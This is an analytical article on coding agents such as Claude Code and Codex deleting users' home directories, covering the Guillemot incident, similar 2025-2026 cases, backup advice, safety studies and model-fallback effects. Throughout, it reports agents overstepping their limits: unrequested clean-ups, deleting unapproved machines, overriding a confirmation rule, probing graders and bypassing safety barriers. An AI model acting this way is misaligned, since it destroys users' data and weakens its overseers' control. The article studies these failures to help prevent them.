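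It is unclear why these logs survived. Claude Code normally stores them in `.claude` in the home directory, where the command should have deleted them. Guillemot may have changed their location with a setting, or made `.claude` a symbolic link to another place, in which case `rm -rf` would have removed only the link. He may also have stopped the command before it reached them, since 24 Канал reports that he tried to stop it, though too late. But an interrupted command would probably have left other files too, and he says only the logs and /tmp remained, so it is a little more likely that the logs were stored elsewhere.

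Claude Code's undo function could not have reversed the deletion. According to Anthropic, the function tracks only changes made with the program's file-editing tools, not those made by shell commands.

The /tmp folder survived because no `rm -rf` ran on the whole of it. Claude Code gives many sessions a folder there for helper scripts and intermediate results, and other agents use /tmp similarly, so it may have held useful drafts as well as junk. Guillemot had set out to delete these files, but they helped him recover the ones he wanted to keep.

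Guillemot's phrase "file system" could mean either ordinary files outside his home directory or the contents of deleted files still on the disk. He then says that "disk recovery can piece together fragments", which suggests that he recovered at least some deleted data.

### What Codex did

Guillemot used OpenAI's Codex to put the pieces together, and wrote that it did so "beautifully". He doesn't describe the method or give the number of files.

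The work suits a coding agent. For a single file, GitHub might have a version from 15 August, the Nix store one from 20 August, and a session log an edit from 24 August. The agent can match these to the same file, apply the changes in order and run the project's tests on the result. It can also easily read another company's logs. *Recovering a Claude Code session your picker will not show you* (Schipper, 2026) describes a session that Claude Code no longer listed after a crash, although the complete log was still on the disk. Because the log was plain text, another program could read it.

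When part of a file is missing, the model may fill the gap with plausible code it made up, and the project may pass its tests even though that code differs from the original. An agent recovering files this way should mark every line it did not find in a surviving copy. Guillemot was pleased with the result, but he posted his verdict on the same day he announced the loss, probably before he had used most of the recovered files.

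### What stayed lost

Guillemot names only one permanent loss, the development environment he had "used for many years", which he planned to rebuild. He doesn't list what it contained, but such an environment usually consists of installed tools, shortcuts, editor settings and small personal scripts.

Although these files are small, they can be harder to recover than a large project. Developers adjust them over years and often never upload them. Agents seldom read them, so they rarely appear in session logs. Even if a recovery tool finds a file's contents on the disk, it may not find the file's name or folder.

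Nix could also have made this part easy. A developer can describe an entire set-up in a few text files, upload them to GitHub and use Nix to recreate it on a new machine. Guillemot used Nix, but he would hardly have needed to give up his environment if he had described all of it this way.

### Which backups would have limited the loss

A snapshot records the state of a file system at one moment. The file system Btrfs can make one almost instantly because it writes each change to a new block instead of overwriting existing data. The snapshot keeps pointing to the old blocks, so only data that changes afterwards takes up extra space.

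In *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?*, the programmer who blogs as AkitaOnRails (2026) recommends file system snapshots as the main protection against agents. If an agent deletes a project at 3 pm, its owner can copy the project back from the 2 pm snapshot in seconds. The 23 snapshots on AkitaOnRails' own machine took up only a few gigabytes. But ext4 has no snapshots (AkitaOnRails, 2026, *Linux users*), so many Linux users would have to change their file system first. A Mac with Time Machine switched on makes a snapshot every hour and keeps it for a day.

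Snapshots make it harder to free space on a disk that is filling up, as Guillemot's was. A snapshot keeps every file that existed when the system made it, so deleting 100 GB of junk frees no space until the snapshots containing it expire. Btrfs users can avoid this by putting /tmp and compiled files in separate subvolumes, sections of the file system that a snapshot of the home directory leaves out.

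Snapshots on the same disk are also useless if the disk fails, so AkitaOnRails also uses a backup program, restic, to copy the home directory to a storage device on the local network at 3 am every day. The backup skips downloaded libraries and compiled files, which would save a lot of time on a machine like Guillemot's. A first copy of 700 GB over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take more than 15 hours.

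The third requirement is that the agent's account cannot delete the backup. Claude Code once deleted a developer's production setup, including the database and its snapshots (Ferreira, *Claude Code deletes developers production setup including its database and snapshots*). AkitaOnRails writes that an agent cannot reach the storage device, but the backup script writes to it through an ordinary folder, /mnt/nas, so an agent with permission to write to that folder could delete the backups. It would be safer to have the storage device fetch the files, or to let the developer's machine add backups but not remove them. Local snapshots should be read-only and belong to the administrator, and the agent should not have the administrator's password.

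The time between backups determines how much work an accident can destroy. Suppose Anna works from 9 am to 6 pm without a break, Monday to Friday, and an agent deletes her home directory at 3:40 pm on a Friday.

| Backup schedule | Last copy | Working time lost | Most she could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour, on the hour | Friday, 3 pm | 40 minutes | 1 hour |
| Every day at 3 am | Friday, 3 am | 6 hours 40 minutes | 9 hours |
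| Every Monday at 3 am | Monday, 3 am | 42 hours 40 minutes | 45 hours |

The daily backup is less useful if agents work through the night. By 3:40 pm they would have worked for 12 hours and 40 minutes since the last copy, and several agents in parallel could have produced far more in that time than anna could alone.

24 Канал reports that Guillemot made no daily backups. If that is right, and if the lost week of work existed only on his machine, a daily backup would have limited the loss to a day at most. Uploading unfinished work to GitHub every evening would have protected his code nearly as well for free, but not the settings he had built up over the years.

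## Similar deletions by coding agents in 2025 and 2026

Other developers lost files to coding agents both before and after Guillemot did. Most of these cases ended with `rm -rf` deleting the wrong folder, but the mistakes that led to the deletions differ, and a precaution against one often does nothing to prevent another.

### Commands that named the wrong path

In December 2025, a Reddit user called u/LovesWorkin asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository and lost most of the files on a Mac. Claude had run a deletion command that ended with a stray `~/`, which stands for the home directory. Claude later found the exact command in the user's log, and Willison (2025) quoted the reply containing it.

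According to an article by Docker, a software company that sells isolated environments for agents, the losses included documents, the stored data of every app and the Keychain, where macOS keeps passwords. Without the Keychain, Claude Code could no longer log in. The SSD had erased the freed blocks before anyone tried to recover the files. Docker offers several guesses about why the agent added `~/`, such as a pattern copied from its training data, but nobody has shown which is right.

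Users had already reported two other path errors to Anthropic that autumn. In the first, from 21 October, Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the root directory while Mike Wolak was using it on Ubuntu inside Windows. The command deleted every file Wolak's account owned, and the log filled with "Permission denied" messages for system folders. Permission prompts were on, but according to Docker they did not show how far the command would expand. Anthropic labelled the report a bug and a security matter.

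The other report, from 28 November, concerned a folder literally named `~`, which Claude Code had created by mistake. A shell leaves `~` unchanged inside quotation marks, so a command such as `mkdir "~"` makes a folder with that name. The agent later tried to remove the folder with `rm -rf ~`, but without quotation marks, the shell replaced `~` with the path of the home directory. `rm -rf ./~` would have deleted the right folder, because the shell expands `~` only at the start of a path.

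Docker has a product to sell, and its account of all three cases relies on users' posts, but the errors it describes are plausible. Claude Code's built-in check on home directories, as Anthropic's 2026 manual describes it, should now catch both `~` and `~/`.

A Codex user on Windows lost a home directory on 4 August 2026, and that kind of check would not have helped. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) reconstructs the case from the user's bug report. The user had asked Codex to look through the logs of earlier sessions. Codex wrote a command that put a log file where a program should go, so the shell tried to run the log line by line.

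The log began with OpenAI's instructions to the model, which included examples of commands it must never run. The instructions set these examples between backticks, and a shell treats text between backticks as a command. A harmless case shows the effect:

```
echo "Never run `date`"
```

This prints "Never run" followed by today's date, because the shell runs `date` first. The log's examples of forbidden commands included `rm -rf $HOME`, which the shell also ran. Codex had discarded the error messages, so nothing revealed the mistake.

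OpenAI had not closed the bug report when Vaughan wrote about it two weeks later. Codex's check for dangerous commands could not recognise the deletion because the command contained only the name of a log file, just as `sh test.sh` contains only the name of a script. OpenAI's example and Opus 4.8's test in Guillemot's case were both written to prevent a deletion, but each put a path to the home directory where a shell could act on it.

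### Home directories mistaken for temporary folders

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in early July 2026. Soon afterwards the investor Matt Shumer wrote that the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac. A few days later the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that the model had deleted his production database. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* describes both complaints.

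A third developer, Joey Kudish, said the model finished his task correctly and then began a clean-up he had not requested. It gave a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, a second agent that handles part of a job, and the subagent started deleting files from his home directory. Kudish had backups, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, answered on X after investigating what he called "a handful of reports". He said the deletions most commonly happened in unprotected full-access mode, when the model tried to point HOME at a temporary folder and deleted the real HOME by mistake. Willison (2026) quoted the statement on 16 July.

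Running a test with a false HOME is a reasonable idea, but the danger comes at the end, when the agent removes the temporary folder. Sottiaux's statement does not include the commands, but they could have looked like this:

```
export HOME=$(mktemp -d)
make test
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

These lines are safe in a single shell. The second runs the project's tests, and the third deletes the folder the first made. But coding agents often start a new shell for each command. If the agent runs the lines separately, the change to HOME is lost when the first shell exits, and the third line deletes /home/anna. If the agent had stored the path in a separate variable, `workdir`, and then lost it, `rm -rf "$workdir"` would have deleted nothing.

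Sottiaux's explanation probably accounts for Shumer's loss. Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode, and Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* connects the HOME error to his case. The explanation does not obviously account for the other two losses. A wrong value in HOME would not normally delete a production database, and Kudish described a wrong path, which may or may not have come from HOME.

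OpenAI's own tests had also found behaviour that was less clearly accidental. The GPT-5.6 system card describes a case in which a user had approved the deletion of three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their running programs and force-deleted coding workspaces that may have held unsaved work. According to eWeek, OpenAI wrote that the model could assume an action was allowed unless it was explicitly forbidden. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that instructions to be especially persistent made this worse. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol also took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5.

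There were probably two problems. The model made a programming mistake about a variable, and it was willing to delete things without asking, which gave it more chances to make such a mistake.

Sottiaux said that the deletions should not happen even in full-access mode. In July, OpenAI promised to publish a full post-mortem and to update the developer message, the standing instructions Codex gives the model, to steer users towards safer settings. News of a fix followed in August, though both accounts cited here are second-hand. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which summarises a report by The Decoder, says that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it. OpenAI also closed a loophole that could turn on full-access mode unintentionally, so some users may not have knowingly accepted the risk. Daily News' *OpenAI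 Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told the model not to reuse system variables such as HOME and trained it further against destructive behaviour.

The Codex deletions are the closest published parallel to Guillemot's.

| Point of comparison | Codex with GPT-5.6 | Guillemot's session |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI's newest flagship | Opus 4.8, after two changes of model |
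| Why HOME came up | The model wanted HOME to point to a temporary folder | The model wanted to show that its script would refuse HOME |
| Fault | The deletion used the real value of HOME | Probably a reused variable that still held the path of HOME |
| Intended target | A temporary folder | Probably the test's temporary files |
| Protection | Usually full access, with no sandbox or automatic review | Permission mode unknown; no sandbox around most of the home directory |
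| Evidence | OpenAI's investigation of a handful of reports | One developer's thread and press reports |
| Company's response | Explanation in July, fixes in August | None in public |

If the press accounts of the variable collision are right, both agents ran a clean-up meant for a temporary folder on a variable that held the home directory's path. Codex tried to change HOME and failed, whereas in Guillemot's session HOME kept its proper value throughout and its path ended up in another variable. A rule against reusing HOME would not have saved his files. Checking the target could have, but only if the check ran after the shell had replaced the variable with its path. The two cases have less in common on a plain reading of Guillemot's thread, in which the delete script failed to block the deletion.

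Three weeks before Guillemot's thread, Claude Opus 5 made a related mistake when a Reddit user, u/Ecstatic-Big5126, asked it to back up a Windows computer. The agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and ran `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"` to remove it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. That path was the user's real profile folder, the Windows equivalent of a home directory.

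The agent was using a Unix-style shell, which writes the Windows path `C:\Users\harih` as `/c/Users/harih`. It apparently expected the Windows form and mistook the other form for a stray copy. According to the user, the agent then replied, "Sorry, typo." Listing the folder's contents before deleting it would probably have exposed the error, since a fresh backup and a profile folder in daily use usually have different contents.

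The command named the folder directly, so Claude Code's check on home directories should have applied if the user was running Claude Code. The check may not have recognised the path in its Unix form, or the user may have approved the command. The only public account is a Reddit post that includes the agent's reply.

### Clean-ups that misjudged what a folder held

An agent can also have the right path but be wrong about what it leads to. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a Windows project in 103 seconds. The French article *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the loss to a clean-up script the agent had written. The script did not recognise certain symbolic links on Windows, so it deleted the project's live files and damaged the local Git data, which should have been the easiest way to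 restore them.

Windows has more than one kind of link. A script that checks for only one kind will treat the others as ordinary folders, enter them and delete whatever it finds. Opus 4.8 had raised this danger in Guillemot's session a month earlier, and the worry was realistic even if his own clean-up script was safe.

The script deleted about 470 files a second, which left little chance of stopping it by hand. A developer who took ten seconds to notice would have lost about 4,700 files. TechRadar notes that the user has since deleted the Reddit post, so the evidence is weak. The number of files and the duration are precise enough to have come from a log, but outsiders cannot check them.

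Claude Cowork's deletion of family photos early in 2026 is better documented. Nick Davidov, the founder of a venture capital firm, had asked Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to organise his wife's desktop. According to Docker, he had given it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files.

Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quotes a screenshot in which Claude explained that its script had run `rm -rf` on "what it thought was a separate empty folder" but was the existing photos folder. The photos were not in the recycle bin, and at first Davidov could not find them in iCloud either. Apple support told him how to restore an earlier state of the account, which iCloud keeps for 30 days.

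This loss was unusually easy to avoid. Unix has a separate command, `rmdir`, that removes only empty folders and otherwise reports an error. If an agent uses it on a folder it wrongly believes is empty, the files survive.

### Deletions without a known cause

In several reported cases, nobody has found the faulty command. In a long thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one student describes asking Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project. Codex instead began deleting files across the whole C: drive. The student noticed only when error messages appeared for protected files. By then Codex had deleted 700 GB, the same amount as in Guillemot's case.

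Another user in the thread, who lost 240 GB, had turned on full access because the agent could not create files in its sandbox without running Python scripts. An Australian user reported on 7 March 2026 that a project suddenly appeared empty, though they had given no command. Files had also vanished from the desktop and other project folders, according to a copy of the thread. The Australian user also had full access on and, like the student, was using GPT-5.4.

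*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) argues that Codex has four layers of protection and that any one of them would have prevented the July deletions. By default, Codex's sandbox lets commands write only to the project's workspace. This restriction would have saved most of Shumer's files, but it might not have saved Lemos's database, which may have been on another machine. The case of the user who lost 240 GB also shows why the default protection does not always stay in place.

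The reports continued with newer models. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, Codex user lasertiger describes asking GPT-6 Sol to reboot a Linux server and puts the cost at more than $10,000. If the account is accurate, the agent damaged systemd, the program that starts the server's other software.

### What studies have measured

Several studies from 2026 use larger samples, though they mostly measure something broader than destroyed files.

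*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 reports of incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files. Of these, 39% were deletions, 44% were unwanted writes, such as replacing a file's contents with invented data, and the rest were leaks of passwords and other secrets. In 42% of the reports, the harm went beyond the project the agent was working on. Among cases where it was known whether the user could recover the data, 23% ended in total loss and 17% in partial loss.

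These percentages come only from reported cases in which something went wrong, so they cannot show how often that happens.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which the agent and the developer were at odds. The agent had gone beyond the request in 10.2% of those episodes, and had made an error in operating the computer, such as a wrong path or a malformed command, in 2.9%. Agents corrected about a fifth of these operating errors themselves, often because an error message exposed the mistake immediately. A successful `rm -rf` prints nothing, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder gets no such warning. Both categories include errors much milder than deletion, so neither figure is a rate of data loss.

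*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested four agent products and six underlying models on 500 harmless requests, in about 7,500 runs. It counted a run as overeager if the agent took a step the user had not authorised, even if the agent also finished the job. One comparison used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the user had consented to. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of scenarios without that statement and 0.0% with it.

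The comparison probably covered 76 scenarios, judging from the published significance value, *p* = 0.00024. The test uses only the pairs whose result changed. If *n* pairs changed and all of them got worse, *p* = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 0.00024 for 13 pairs, and 13 is 17.1% of 76. Seventy-six scenarios is a small sample, but 13 changes in the same direction are very unlikely to be chance. A benchmark that spells out the agent's permissions may therefore make the agent look much safer than it is with an ordinary request such as "tidy up my temporary files".

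*InfraBench* (2026) tested agents on running and repairing servers. A review of the logs from 515 trials flagged 27 actions, including 22 attempts to probe the grading system and three destructive file operations. In one of these operations, an agent deleted the live data of a database copy it was supposed to repair. If the three operations came from different trials, they occurred in 0.6% of trials. The true share could be higher, because the published findings don't show that the reviewers examined every action.

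Other benchmarks define the harm differently, which makes their results hard to combine:

- *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) counts a run if a file from the original project is missing at the end and nobody asked for its removal. A deletion elsewhere on the disk does not count.
- *SNARE* (2026) flags any unrequested difference in the workspace's files, so an agent that leaves a stray note behind fails in the same way as one that erases a folder.
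- *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) asks whether a careful agent could have finished the task without the damage. Its examples include a distinction that fits Guillemot's original request: a user may want an agent to delete the temporary files it generated, but not unrelated files in /tmp.
- *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) plants marked records in a database and counts those still missing or altered after an attempt at recovery. It compares the database before and after each trial and ignores the agent's own account.

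The last of these measures is closest to what users care about. Under a similar rule, Davidov's photos would not count as lost, and the score for Guillemot's session would depend on how much Codex reconstructed.

None of these studies gives the chance that an agent will erase a home directory during ordinary work. If this happened once in 100,000 sessions, even a benchmark with 7,500 runs would have about a 93% chance of recording no cases. At the same rate, developers running a million sessions a day would lose an average of ten home directories daily.

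### What incident reports cannot show

No public account gives the number of sessions that end without harm, so the rate of deletions can't be calculated. OpenAI could presumably estimate how many sessions used GPT-5.6 in full-access mode, but it described the deletions only as a "handful" and extremely rare. A dozen deletions in 10,000 sessions would be alarming, but if there were 100 million sessions, a developer would have more reason to worry about disk failure.

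Dramatic cases also spread further. The December 2025 post about the Mac gained more than 1,500 upvotes within hours, and technology sites in several languages covered Guillemot's loss. Someone who loses one folder to an agent and restores it from Git has little reason to post about it, so the public cases make total disasters look more typical than they are.

Some deletions go unreported because nobody notices them in time. Vaughan describes another Codex fault from August 2026, in which 417 session logs disappeared while the program was running. Codex recorded no error, and the user received no notice for about four hours. Public reports may therefore undercount accidents and overstate how severe the typical one is.

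Most reports, like Guillemot's, rely on the user or the agent's own explanation for the cause. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the July deletions as realised harm. However, the explanation for that classification is AI-generated and based on a press article, so the entry does not independently confirm the users' accounts.

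For the same reasons, the number of public cases cannot show whether Claude Code or Codex is safer. The totals depend on how many people use each program, what they use it for and how many of them turn off its protections.

### What still recurs

The reports are enough to show that certain mistakes are possible, and some have occurred with both companies' agents. The clearest example is deleting the wrong files during clean-up. Kudish's files disappeared after the model had finished his task, the Opus 5 user's while the agent was removing what it took to be its own mistake, and Shumer's probably while the agent was removing a temporary folder. An agent may take less care over clean-up than over the main task, and users are likely to stop watching once the main task is done.

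Agents also tend to delete a folder based on an assumption about it, without looking inside first. The assumption was that the folder was temporary in OpenAI's cases, a misplaced backup in the Opus 5 case, and empty in Davidov's. Each assumption was easy to check. `rm -rf` makes the habit worse because it deletes the folder even if the assumption is wrong.

More capable models still make these errors. The Codex deletions involved OpenAI's flagship model at the time, and the "Sorry, typo" case involved a model Anthropic had released two weeks earlier. Newer models may make such errors less often, but public reports are not enough to tell.

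Docker argues that all such cases have the same cause, which is that the agent runs with its user's full permissions, and that isolation would contain the damage. This is largely right for home directories, but less convincing for files the user asked the agent to work on. Davidov wanted Cowork to organise a desktop, and a sandbox that included the photos would have let the same command delete them.

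## Whether the change of model caused the loss

Tom's Hardware said the automatic downgrade "may have contributed" to the loss, while 24 Канал's summary blamed it outright. The claim raises three questions: whether the change came before the error, whether it made the error more likely, and whether Fable 5 would have avoided it.

The change almost certainly came first, since Guillemot's step-by-step posts put both switches before the delete script and its test.

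Fable 5 would probably have avoided the error, but so would Opus 4.8 on a second attempt. A model's output varies from one run to the next, and agents very rarely erase a home directory. Unless something in Guillemot's session made the mistake unusually likely, he would probably have kept his files if he had restarted from the first flag with either model.

Whether the change of model raised the risk depends on what would have happened without it. If Fable 5 had finished its own review, it might never have written a delete script. If the session had stayed on Opus 5 after the first flag, Opus 5 would have made the decisions instead.

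### Why the change may have raised the risk

Opus 4.8 was the weakest programmer of the three. Anthropic published these scores, in per cent, when it released Opus 5:

| Test | Task | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing real problems in active software projects | 80 | 79.2 | 69.2 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 113 long programming tasks | 69.7 | 68.8 | 59.0 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Writing changes good enough for a project to accept | 53.5 | 53.4 | 46.5 |
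| Frontier-Bench 0.1 | 74 hard tasks on the command line | 33.8 | 43.3 | 21.1 |

On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 failed 31% of the tasks, about one and a half times Fable 5's 20%. Fable 5 and Opus 5 score nearly the same except on Frontier-Bench, where Fable 5's score may understate its ability. In Anthropic's run of that test, which gave Fable 5 almost the same score, safety classifiers flagged 42% of Fable 5's requests and caused Opus 4.8 to be used in 26% of attempts. For Opus 5, the figures were 5% and 4%.

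These tests measure how often models do tasks badly rather than how often they lose files. In the reconstructed test, Opus 4.8 more likely overlooked the problem than failed to understand it, because all three models could almost certainly explain that a shell variable keeps its last value after a loop. Stronger models also overlook things, though presumably less often.

The timing of the model change may have made matters worse. If the classifiers wrongly flagged the review of a deletion script as an attack, they are likely to bring in a weaker model when a mistake would do the most damage.

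Opus 4.8 also had to continue work that another model had planned. Recent research suggests that this usually helps.

### Studies of one model taking over from another

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, tested such handovers on 500 real software problems. The team, at Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, used a weaker and a stronger model from each of two companies: Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. They changed models at seven different points, in both directions, and made 58,000 runs in all. When the stronger model started and the weaker one finished, the share of problems solved was as follows:

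| Who did the work | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Stronger, then weaker with only the edited files | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Stronger, then weaker with the full history | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Stronger model alone | 75.8% | 85.8% |

Handing over to the weaker model therefore made results about 10 percentage points worse in one pair and 5 in the other, compared with letting the stronger model finish. But the weaker model did much better than it would have alone, and it benefited from reading what the stronger one had tried. If the same holds for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, the inherited design helped, and the only disadvantage was that a weaker model finished the job.

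The timing of the handover also matters. *AgentBaton* (2026) describes tasks in which Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model, failed after an early handover and succeeded after a later one. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol was fitting curves to laboratory measurements. Qwen failed when it took over after Sol had looked at the data but before Sol had worked out what the horizontal axis meant. It was able to finish when the handover came after Sol had worked out and checked the conversion. The three published examples were chosen to illustrate this pattern, so they don't show how common it is.

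By this standard, Guillemot's session probably changed models at a bad moment. Opus 4.8 itself raised the symbolic-link problem, which suggests it took over before the review reached its conclusions. It may also have lacked the reasoning behind Fable 5's last, interrupted answer.

*Handoff Debt* (2026) also studies coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, but its 2,172 test runs measure a different problem, the effort a new agent spends rediscovering what the previous one had learned.

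*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) found that switching can also affect ordinary conversations. The study paired nine models in every combination, with one model writing the early answers and the other only the last. In a test of following instructions that build up over three turns, switching changed the second model's success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points, compared with when it wrote the whole conversation. The largest gain came when GPT-5-nano, a small model, took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from Sonnet 4.5, its success rate rose by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

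In a second test, with questions about a written passage, some models stuck to earlier answers instead of rechecking the passage. A coding agent could inherit a wrong assumption in the same way. But Opus 4.8 did question the design it took over.

Three of these four studies used coding agents, so their results apply fairly directly to sessions like Guillemot's. But they measured solved tasks and wasted effort, so a run that fixed the software and also deleted the user's photos would still count as a success.

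### Tests of destructive actions

Fable 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's direct test of destructiveness. For the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic collected sessions from its own use of Claude Code in which a Claude model had done something destructive without adequate permission, such as deleting files or altering a production database. It stopped each session just before the destructive act and let different models continue for up to eight actions. When a model opened a file from the original session, it received the real contents. Opus 4.7 simulated the results of other commands, then scored each continuation from 0 to 10 on measures such as destructiveness.

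The test used Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8, and its destructive actions tended to have wider effects. It was also more likely to bypass safety barriers and go beyond the request. These differences were statistically significant, but overall Anthropic flagged only 1–2% of sessions for destructive behaviour.

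In a broader audit of about 2,900 simulated sessions per model, Mythos 5 was also slightly more reckless with its tools than Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 had improved on the two Opus models before it, but people who tried it before release complained that it deleted files when this was "only debatably necessary".

Anthropic concluded from a similar audit, with about 3,200 sessions per model, that Opus 5 was its safest model yet at avoiding reckless actions that are hard to reverse. In a separate test, each model had to investigate a failing job when the right response was to leave the machines alone. Opus 5 got every case right, and other recent models came close.

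Even Opus 5 sometimes deletes things it should not. In one audited session, the model had a reminder that deleting data required the user's confirmation in the current turn. It quoted the rule in its private reasoning, decided that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" was enough, and deleted all 120 jobs.

If Anthropic's tests are a good guide, the change from Fable 5 to Opus 5 made the session safer, and the later change to Opus 4.8 undid part of that gain. When Anthropic ran the audit on Opus 5 with its classifiers on, the results were slightly worse on several measures because flagged requests fell back to Opus 4.8, a less well-behaved model.

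Anthropic still considers Opus 5 safer with fallback than without, since Opus 4.8 can give an attacker less help. That is a good argument about misuse but not about accidents, because deleting a home directory takes no special ability.

The tests mainly measure whether a model avoids actions it has no permission to take. Guillemot's loss involved a choice of that kind, to use his real home directory in a test. If the press accounts of a variable collision are right, it also involved an ordinary programming mistake. The published evidence slightly favours Opus 4.8 over Fable 5 at avoiding unauthorised actions, and favours Fable 5 at avoiding programming mistakes.

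### Why the change may not have mattered

Stronger models have made similar errors with no fallback involved. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship when it deleted users' home directories, and Opus 5 deleted a user's profile folder during a backup.

Fable 5 also started the chain of events by reviewing the script without being asked. If it had continued, it could have written its own delete script and tried it on the home directory. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 is more likely than Opus 4.8 to go beyond a request makes this more plausible.

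Nothing on Guillemot's machine stopped the command once the agent had issued it, and that would have been equally true with Fable 5.

It is also possible that the change of model was a coincidence. Suppose that 5% of Fable 5 sessions involve a fallback, the upper limit Anthropic gave at launch, and that a fallback has no effect on accidents. One accident in 20 would then happen in a session with a fallback anyway. If a fallback doubled the risk, the share would be about one in 10:

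(0.05 × 2) / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

A single accident after a fallback is therefore weak evidence that the fallback is dangerous, because such an accident is only about twice as likely if the fallback is dangerous as if it is harmless. Flagged sessions may also be riskier whichever model does the work, because a mistake in work on deletion scripts can do more damage.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the press reports made. The last switch, from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, probably raised the risk, since Opus 5 was better at programming and more careful in Anthropic's tests. It is unclear whether Opus 4.8 was more dangerous than Fable 5. The missing barrier explains more of the loss than either comparison, because without it one bad command was enough to delete a home directory.

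### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could adapt Anthropic's test of destructive actions into a direct experiment. They would need the log of Guillemot's session and a virtual machine with a home directory full of dummy files. They would replay the session up to the first flag, let a model continue from there, and compare the disk before and after. Then they would discard the machine and repeat the test on a fresh copy.

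The researchers would divide the runs into four groups:

| Who does the work | What the group would show |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 throughout | The risk without any change of model |
| Fable 5, then Opus 5 | The risk if the session had stopped at the first switch |
| Fable 5, then Opus 5, then Opus 4.8 | The risk of what actually happened |
| Opus 4.8 throughout | Whether the handover itself helps or harms |

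Only Anthropic or a partner with access to Mythos 5 could easily run the first group, because Fable 5's classifiers would otherwise keep interrupting it. Every group would need the same user replies, permission settings and tools.

Anthropic noticed that a model acts more destructively when it continues its own earlier sessions, because Anthropic had picked those sessions for that model's bad behaviour. An experiment that began just before Opus 4.8's faulty test would be unfair to Opus 4.8 for the same reason. Starting at the first flag reduces this bias. Adding a few dozen similar clean-up jobs from other users would reduce it further and show whether the result holds beyond one developer's machine.

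The main difficulty in comparing the models is that the error is rare. Suppose Opus 4.8 would erase the home directory in 1 run out of 1,000 and Fable 5 in 1 out of 2,000. If the researchers ran each model 1,000 times, they could expect one deletion from Opus 4.8 and would have a 22% chance of seeing none from either model. If they saw one deletion from Opus 4.8 and none from Fable 5, they would learn almost nothing about which model makes the error more often.

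A standard formula gives the number of runs, *n*, that each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Error rate with Opus 4.8 | Error rate with Fable 5 | Runs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | About 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |
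| 0.1% | 0.05% | About 47,000 |

In each row, Opus 4.8 is twice as likely as Fable 5 to make the error, but the number of runs needed grows tenfold as the error becomes ten times rarer, and the cost grows with it. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Fable 5 cost an average of $17.32 per task on one coding test. At that price, 47,000 runs would cost about $814,000 for the Fable 5 group alone.

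The researchers could run a cheaper version that counts near misses, recording every run in which the agent passes the real home directory to a deletion tool, even if the tool refuses. If that happened in 10% of runs with one model and 5% with the other, 430 runs per group would be enough, and the Fable 5 runs would cost about $7,400. However, a model with more near misses would not necessarily cause more losses, since it may also be better at catching them.

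### Switching, pausing or refusing

Whatever the result of such an experiment, Anthropic would still have to choose how to respond when a classifier flags a request. It can switch to a weaker model, pause until the user decides, or refuse.

| Response | Help for an attacker | Interrupted work | Risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Whatever the weaker model can give | Almost none | The weaker model carries on, perhaps with nobody watching |
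| Pause | The same, if the user chooses the weaker model | Work stops until the user returns | A person can check the work first, but may not |
| Refuse | None from that request | The user must rephrase or start again | No further actions, but perhaps a half-finished job |

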